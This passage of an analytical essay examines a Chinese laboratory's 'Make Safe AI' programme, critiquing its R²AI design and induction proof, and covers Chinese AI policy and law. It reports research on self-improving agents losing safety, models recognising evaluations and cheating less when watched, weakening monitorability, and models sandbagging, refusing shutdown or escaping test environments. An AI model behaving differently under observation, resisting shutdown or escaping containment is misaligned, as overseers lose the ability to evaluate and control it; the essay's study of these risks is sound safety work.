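| 5. Verifiable reflection | The system can prove that its guarantees hold | Formal verification |

SafeWork-R1 would fit level 3, since it reasons about risk but stopped learning when its training ended.

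The new scheme includes all the methods that the laboratory criticises. The paper's introduction gives RLHF as an example of "Make AI Safe", but a few pages later the paper places it in level 1 of "Make Safe AI". The Attacker does red teaming, and the fast filter is a guardrail. Sun and colleagues cite the same work on guardrail models twice, once as an ingredient of the filter and once as an example of the external safeguards that R²AI is meant to improve on. They add that R²AI could run outside another AI system as a "supervisory module", which would make the whole design an add-on.

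They answer that ordinary red teaming finds failures at fixed points in time, whereas R²AI would run attack, judgement and retraining as a continuous loop. That would change how the work is organised, but a developer that attacks each new model and trains the next one on the results already runs a slower version of the loop, with people doing more of the work. So R²AI would automate and speed up "Make AI Safe" more than replace it.

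### The proof and its premises

The formal case for safe-by-coevolution is a short proof by induction. Let Aₜ be the AI system at step t, and let M be the safety margin, the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe. Sun and colleagues assume two things:

- **Starting premise:** at some time t₀ there is a system in M.
- **Upgrade premise:** there is an upgrade mechanism C such that, whenever Aₜ is in M, the next version Aₜ₊₁ = C(Aₜ) is in M too.

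It follows that the system stays in M at every later step. The induction is valid, but it depends almost entirely on the upgrade premise, which already assumes that each individual step keeps the system in M.

As written, the upgrade premise is also too easy to satisfy. A mechanism that changes nothing would satisfy it, because a system in M would stay in M. The hard part is finding a mechanism that keeps the system in M while making it more capable, and the formula does not include capability. The proof therefore does not show whether safety and capability can rise together, which is the claim the laboratory most needs to support.

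The premise also has to hold without exception. If each upgrade has a 99% chance of leaving a safe system safe, the chance that a hundred upgrades all do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Raising that to 99% would require each upgrade to have about a 99.99% chance. R²AI is meant to update its filter whenever it finds a hole, so it might not take long to reach a hundred upgrades.

A system can in principle stay safe forever if the risk from each upgrade shrinks fast enough. If the chance of failure is 1% at the first upgrade and halves each time, the total risk over endless upgrades is at most 2%. If it shrinks more slowly, to 1/2 of 1% at the second upgrade, 1/3 of 1% at the third and so on, failure eventually becomes certain, though it may take an extremely long time. Sun and colleagues expect the safety mechanisms to improve with practice, but give no reason to think the risk per upgrade would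 fall at any particular rate as the system grew more powerful.

Reset-and-recover is the natural response to this arithmetic, because a system that can be repaired doesn't need a perfect record. If each upgrade has a 1% chance of causing a failure, and each later step has a 50% chance of detecting and repairing it, the system would be unsafe about 2% of the time in the long run. If the chance of detection and repair is only 5%, that rises to about 17%. For failures that people can notice and undo, this is a much better argument for R²AI than the induction. The argument is weaker for harm that has already spread beyond the system, since restoring an older model would not take the script back from the fraudster. It doesn't work at all for the red-line catastrophes, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that advanced AI cannot tolerate individual failures the way biological systems can.

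The proof keeps M fixed, but in the design the system also redefines M when it recovers from a serious failure. Suppose M covers attacks in text, and criminals then discover an attack that works through recorded speech. The system may have been inside M the whole time it was causing harm. Once M includes speech, the earlier proof no longer applies, because a system inside the old margin may be outside the new one. The guarantee therefore covers only the dangers currently listed, which is the fault that the laboratory finds in Guaranteed Safe AI.

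In R²AI, the internal evaluators improve in the same loop as the system they judge. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, warn that a judge that has adapted to a system's outputs may become more permissive, while a stricter judge can make an unchanged system look worse. They recommend rescoring saved versions with both the old and the new judge, and leaving approval to an authority that the update cannot alter. They also warn that changes that are safe individually may not be safe together. R²AI faces this risk because its filter adapts to a slow model that is itself changing.

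### Evidence on the upgrade premise

Neither the R²AI paper nor Sun and colleagues' ICML slides contain an experiment. The slides still list "low defense cost" as an advantage of "Make Safe AI" and call it resilient "across all risk levels". The laboratory does not appear to have published a working version of the whole design, though it trained Safin-1.5 on successful attacks, which resembles one part of the loop.

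Research on other systems shows that models can become less safe as they train themselves, which is a difficulty for the upgrade premise. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the laboratory that appeared in the same month as the R²AI paper, tested models that had improved themselves by setting and solving their own coding problems. All of them became less safe, although nothing in the training data was openly harmful. Safety declined gradually in the two models that the researchers tracked through 200 training steps.

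Memory alone could have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent store lessons from three rounds of ordinary programming work, without changing the underlying model. The agent's refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. In a simulated customer-service job, another agent behaved stably for dozens of rounds, then deteriorated sharply after receiving a high rating for granting one unreasonable refund. Such a sudden change is hard to catch with periodic checks.

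Repairs were only partly successful. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's safe rate from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original rate. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references instead of rules brought refusals back up to 66.9%. These results show that safety doesn't keep up with capability by default, and that retraining may not restore it. Going back to a saved version would restore the old behaviour but lose whatever the system had learned since. None of these systems had R²AI's safety loop, so the results don't refute that design.

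*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) describes models from three families that improved themselves under different constraints. With no constraint, capability rose and safety collapsed. A reward model that penalised unsafe answers slowed the decline. The best method identified the internal circuit responsible for refusals and penalised changes to it, which kept safety above 95% while capability rose as much as it did without constraints. The researchers also ran longer tests of up to 5,000 steps.

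This suggests that something close to the upgrade premise can hold, at least for known kinds of harm. But the successful method worked by keeping the safety mechanism fixed while the rest of the model changed. R²AI's Verifier, which sends back a signal when an answer is unsafe, is closer to the reward model that did less well. Anchoring a circuit gives resistance but doesn't teach a model about dangers the circuit never covered.

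*SafeCoEvo* (2026) comes closest to testing R²AI's idea of learning at two speeds. It describes a system that protects AI agents while they work. One part quickly updates explicit safety rules, while a guard model learns more slowly from accumulated cases. The fast updates made the agents both safer and more useful than a fixed version did, and the benefit persisted when the researchers replaced the model doing the tasks. Training the guard added a further gain, mostly in the interactions that followed its update. These results are encouraging for continual learning, but they also show that the learning can take place in protections around a model, which is the "Make AI Safe" approach.

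*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) supports R²AI's approach of learning from the outside world. It presents a theoretical argument, with experiments, that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving in complete isolation without its safety decaying. That result would not apply to R²AI as long as users kept giving it feedback.

### Whether anyone can check the margin

Both premises are about whether a system is in M, which someone has to check in practice. R²AI's Verifier does this mainly by judging responses to simulated attacks in the wind tunnel, so its verdicts are reliable only if the system behaves the same way outside it.

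Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. In one test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines models before release, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs (ifeng Tech, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than its researchers anticipated (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026).

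*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) describes tests by the Singapore firm Neo Research on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI. Within a few months, these developers' models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models.

A model can suspect a test and still behave as it would anywhere else, so the 96% figure doesn't show that AISI's results were wrong. There is less evidence on whether suspecting a test changes behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, signs of test awareness inside Mythos 5.2 were connected to a concrete choice it made. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change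 in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment and calls it very tentative. When a line was added to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while the previous version's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%.

If that result holds up more widely, it is a particular problem for R²AI because R²AI uses the wind tunnel for training as well as testing. Rewarding a system for good behaviour under simulated attack could make the system safer everywhere, or could teach it to recognise the simulation, and the Verifier would score it highly either way. Sun and colleagues want to base the simulated attacks on data from real use, which should make them harder to recognise. They also treat real-world performance as the final test of safety, but that test comes after release, when a failure can do harm.

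A mathematical proof about the system itself would avoid the difficulty, because it would not depend on observed behaviour. Sun and colleagues mention a formal checker as one possible Verifier. But they place provable guarantees at level 5, the highest on their scale, although their starting premise requires a verifiably safe system before the first upgrade.

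## The idea in Chinese policy and in the laboratory's own practice

While its researchers worked on SafeWork-R1 and R²AI, the laboratory also took its argument to other scientists and to the officials who regulate AI in China. In July 2025 it took part in the fourth IDAIS meeting, in Shanghai, where the scientists' joint statement called for research into AI that is safe by design. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin launched these meetings in 2023, according to Tsinghua AIR. The statement is evidence that the aim has support well outside China, but not that the laboratory persuaded anyone. Ideas also reached the laboratory from the dialogues. Yang and colleagues had taken their red lines from IDAIS, and Bengio had helped to write the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal a year before the Shanghai meeting. At the London meeting in April 2026, the scientists turned to misuse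 and called on governments to act together against AI-driven cyberattacks and the spread of biological threats.

### Zhou's case to officials

In 2026 Zhou wrote an article for *China Cyberspace*, the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. According to the research firm Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he complained that companies build models first and add guardrails later, and argued that China should stop treating safety as an afterthought. He had made the same complaint in 2024, but this time he was addressing the regulator's own readers. Publication in the magazine does not commit the CAC to his view.

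When he closed the main forum at WAIC that July, Zhou added that AI can act on people's behalf but cannot take responsibility for them. He also said that people should never hand over agency to AI faster than they can verify it, as Jiemian News reported in *周伯文：AI可以代表人行动，但不能代表人负责* (2026).

This rule is easier to use than the AI-45° Law. It only limits how much people delegate, so nobody can break it by being too safe. A company can also apply it to one job at a time, for example by letting an agent recommend refunds but not issue them until staff can check its decisions reliably. Someone still has to decide how much checking is enough, and the checking has to come from outside the system, however well its designers built safety in. If AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, as AISI found, companies that followed Zhou's rule would have to delegate some tasks more slowly.

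In the interview where he compared development and safety to mountaineering, Zhou also distinguished the risks of AI as a tool from its risks as a thinking agent. A tool that finds software flaws can help attackers exploit them or defenders repair them. He compared the thinking agent to a tiger cub that looks sweet when small but may turn on people once grown. Intrinsic safety suits the thinking agent better than the tool, because the harm a tool does depends heavily on who uses it. Zhou argued for governance on the grounds that even leading experts misjudge how technology and society interact. According to Fan and Jiang, his example was Geoffrey Hinton's failed prediction that radiologists would lose their jobs within five years.

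### What official guidance asks for

President Xi Jinping spoke at the same conference, and The Paper (2026), a Shanghai news outlet, quotes his speech in *为智能时代立心，为文明进步开路*. Xi asked for close attention to AI's 内生 ("endogenous") and derivative risks. He also asked for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, all of which work from outside the model, to keep AI under human control.

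The same list appears almost word for word in *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (*人工智能安全治理框架3.0*), which the National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (2026) published on 14 September. The committee wrote it under the CAC's guidance, with help from research institutes and companies, according to the CAC's own account 网信中国, in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). It sorts the risks of AI into three classes:

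| Class of risk | Source | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent (内生) | Weaknesses in models, algorithms, data, computing facilities and their environment | Invented answers, poisoned training data, loss of chip supplies |
| Application | Failures and misuse when people put AI to work | Agents that exceed their permissions, AI-assisted cyberattacks |
| Derivative (衍生) | Wider effects on society | Damage to social structures and ethical norms, loss of human control |

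The laboratory and the committee therefore use 内生安全 for different things. The laboratory uses it for safety that comes from within the model. The committee's phrase 内生安全风险 describes risks that come from AI's own components, including foreign export controls on chips. Developers can reduce many of these risks with outside protections, such as a filter that catches an attack prompt, so an official can take inherent risks seriously without accepting the laboratory's method. The committee's usage isn't a reply to Zhou, either. The first edition of the committee's document, in 2024, already concentrated on inherent and application risks, according to the legal scholar Wen Yuheng in an interview with CCTV News, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

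The committee comes closest to Zhou's diagnosis in its entry on unreliable safety mechanisms, which warns that a model cannot effectively internalise safety rules when developers do too little safety alignment during training. Zhou would agree that safety has to be inside the model, but the committee's concern is a lack of alignment, and Sun and colleagues list alignment fine-tuning under "Make AI Safe". The committee also describes models that refuse to shut down, or that deliberately do worse when they detect a test, and treats these behaviours as challenges to control and evaluation.

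The framework has a section on technical countermeasures for inherent risks and separate guidelines for model developers. The duty most like "Make Safe AI" in CCTV News's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) is that companies should embed safety requirements in every stage of a product's life, from design and development to launch, operation and retirement. This requirement concerns process, so a company could write down its safety requirements at the start of a project and meet them with a filter added at the end.

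The officials and experts in that report mostly emphasised testing. Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre wanted regular professional tests for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a combination of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. They want better guardrails and testing, whereas Zhou objects that companies leave safety to guardrails in the first place. The two positions are compatible, since a model with built-in safety would still need tests, but the officials' proposals would not push companies to change how they build models.

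### What the law requires

Framework 3.0 is guidance, but companies have reason to follow it. Regulators can use it as a ruler for judging them, as Wen put it, and compliance may win customers' trust.

Binding law is less specific about design. The AI clause in Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and supervision. Zou Xuegeng (2026), a law professor, quotes the clause in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*. The amendments also raised the maximum fine to 10 million yuan for network operators whose failures have especially serious consequences.

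In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court added guidance on AI disputes. Courts will generally ask whether someone was at fault, taking into account the setting and the system's autonomy and technical transparency. If a model generates defamatory content, its provider becomes liable when it learns of the problem and fails to act in time, which encourages providers to fix problems quickly. The general test of fault might support Zhou's programme more, because a developer that had designed its system carefully would have a better defence, but courts have yet to work out how to apply the test.

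China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI already require providers to take steps against discrimination when they design algorithms and select training data, as well as at later stages. The duty covers one kind of harm, and providers can choose how to meet it. As Zou describes them, neither Article 20 nor the court's guidance extends it into a general duty to build safe models.

A broader law may follow. On 27 May 2026 the government announced that it would speed up research on comprehensive AI legislation, according to the industry digest *网信产业动态周报* (2026). Zhou's idea will compete with others, such as those in *中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century* that warns against early, strict and across-the-board regulation. The essay splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into 能 (roughly "ability") and 智 (roughly "wisdom"), and traces many of AI's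 risks to a mismatch between them. It proposes that legislators fit both to the task at hand. Like Zhou, it treats imbalance as the underlying problem, but it looks for a solution in how people use a system as well as in the system itself.

### The laboratory's risk assessments

The laboratory also tests leading AI models for severe risks. It wrote the testing framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Chen and colleagues published the first results in July 2025. Their method breaks each risk into the environment in which people deploy a model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. The 45-degree chart does not include the environment or the user, though both affect the risk. An agent that can find software flaws, for example, is more dangerous with open internet access than in isolation, and in a criminal's hands than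 in a bank's.

The seven areas are cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research that escapes human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. A model in the green zone is below the yellow line. Chen and colleagues found that every model they tested was in the green or yellow zone. No model crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were also in the green zone for self-replication and deception, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

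In February 2026 the laboratory published version 1.5 of the assessment, which covers five of the areas and leaves out biological and chemical risks and collusion. The researchers made the cyberattack scenarios more complex and tested whether AI models could persuade one another. For uncontrolled AI research, they studied agents that go wrong as they expand their own memories and tools, the problem that Shao and colleagues had found in agents that learn from experience. They also tested ways of reducing the risks, which makes this version more useful to developers than colour-coded ratings alone.

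These results go out of date quickly. In Framework 3.0, published fourteen months after the first assessment, the committee reports that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step cyberattacks on their own, and that some models have escaped from test environments and broken into real systems. The earlier finding that no model had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks applies only to the models of mid-2025.

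On his list of publications, Zhou says the AI-45° Law guided the 2025 assessment. He adds that international AI safety institutions have adopted it, but names none. The assessment does use the law's coloured lines, but it checks finished models from outside, and Zhou criticises this kind of safety work for coming too late. Testing finished models also has an advantage, because the laboratory can assess any company's model without having helped design it.

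### The laboratory's own models

The laboratory could support its law most directly by following it. With each new generation of Intern, its main family of capability models, it could publish safety scores beside the capability scores, using the same tests each time. There is little evidence that the laboratory follows the law when it develops these models. SafeLadder's developers did apply their method to InternVL3-78B, one of the laboratory's own models, but they did so after the original was complete, producing a separate research version.

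At WAIC 2026 the laboratory launched 书生·端砚, an Intern platform that supports scientists from the first hypothesis through to physical experiments. Fan and Jiang's interview reports Zhou's hopes for its use in original research but no safety results. An interview might leave such results out, and the laboratory may have tested the platform thoroughly. The platform would be a good case for applying the law, because the same support could also help users with dangerous biology or chemistry, one of the laboratory's seven risk areas.

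Zhou blamed safety's lag on underinvestment, and the laboratory decides how to divide its own money and computing power, so that division offers another way to check whether it is following its director's advice. Fan and Jiang write that committees led by young researchers set the directions and budgets in each field, and that a special centre gives extra computing power and staff to unconventional ideas. They do not mention a share for safety. If the laboratory published the proportion of its computing power that went to safety research each year, outsiders could make this check without having to agree on how to measure safety.

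### Whether the law adds to the official line

Balancing development and security was Chinese policy before Zhou drew his chart. According to Zou, the principle of giving the two equal weight comes from the rules on synthetic media and generative AI, which took effect in 2023. Zou compares AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (2026), a government research institute, writes in *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* that industry needs a "safety core" inside its "development flywheel". In July 2026, Zhou praised the official strategy for its rare consistency, which he contrasted with the reversals of American parties and the disagreements among European governments.

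These parallels in wording suggest that the law mainly restates existing policy as a chart, though this is an inference and not a charge made by any named critic. If so, the law's vagueness is convenient, because a government can use a principle without units or a permitted range to justify almost any balance it chooses. The parallels also make it hard to credit Zhou with a change in policy, since officials could have written the same sentences without him.

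Zhou's law goes further than official policy in one respect. In Framework 3.0, the committee gives development and safety equal weight but calls innovation and development the "first priority". Zhou's law gives neither priority and doesn't allow safety to lag for long. Sun and colleagues already place the leading models below the law's line, so a regulator who took the law literally would have grounds to demand more safety work before the next advance in capability. Zhou's rule about delegation would support the same demand.

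Open models are a stronger argument for his programme than the chart is. As the committee notes, users can remove or weaken the safety mechanisms of an open model, and its developer cannot repair every copy. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can block attacks in the interface, but a downloaded model doesn't include that protection. Fan and Jiang write that China's open models have reached a world-class level, while American companies seem to be moving towards closed ones. Chinese developers therefore have a particularly practical reason to want safety inside the model itself.

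Chinese organisations are starting to treat open models as a separate problem. In November 2026 five people from Concordia AI and three from the developer Z.AI produced the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Safety built into an open model has to survive any changes users make to it, but the public version of Safin-1.5 regained much of its dangerous knowledge after ordinary further training. If the planned AI law includes a design requirement, a useful one would be for developers to test their open models without filters, before and after such training.
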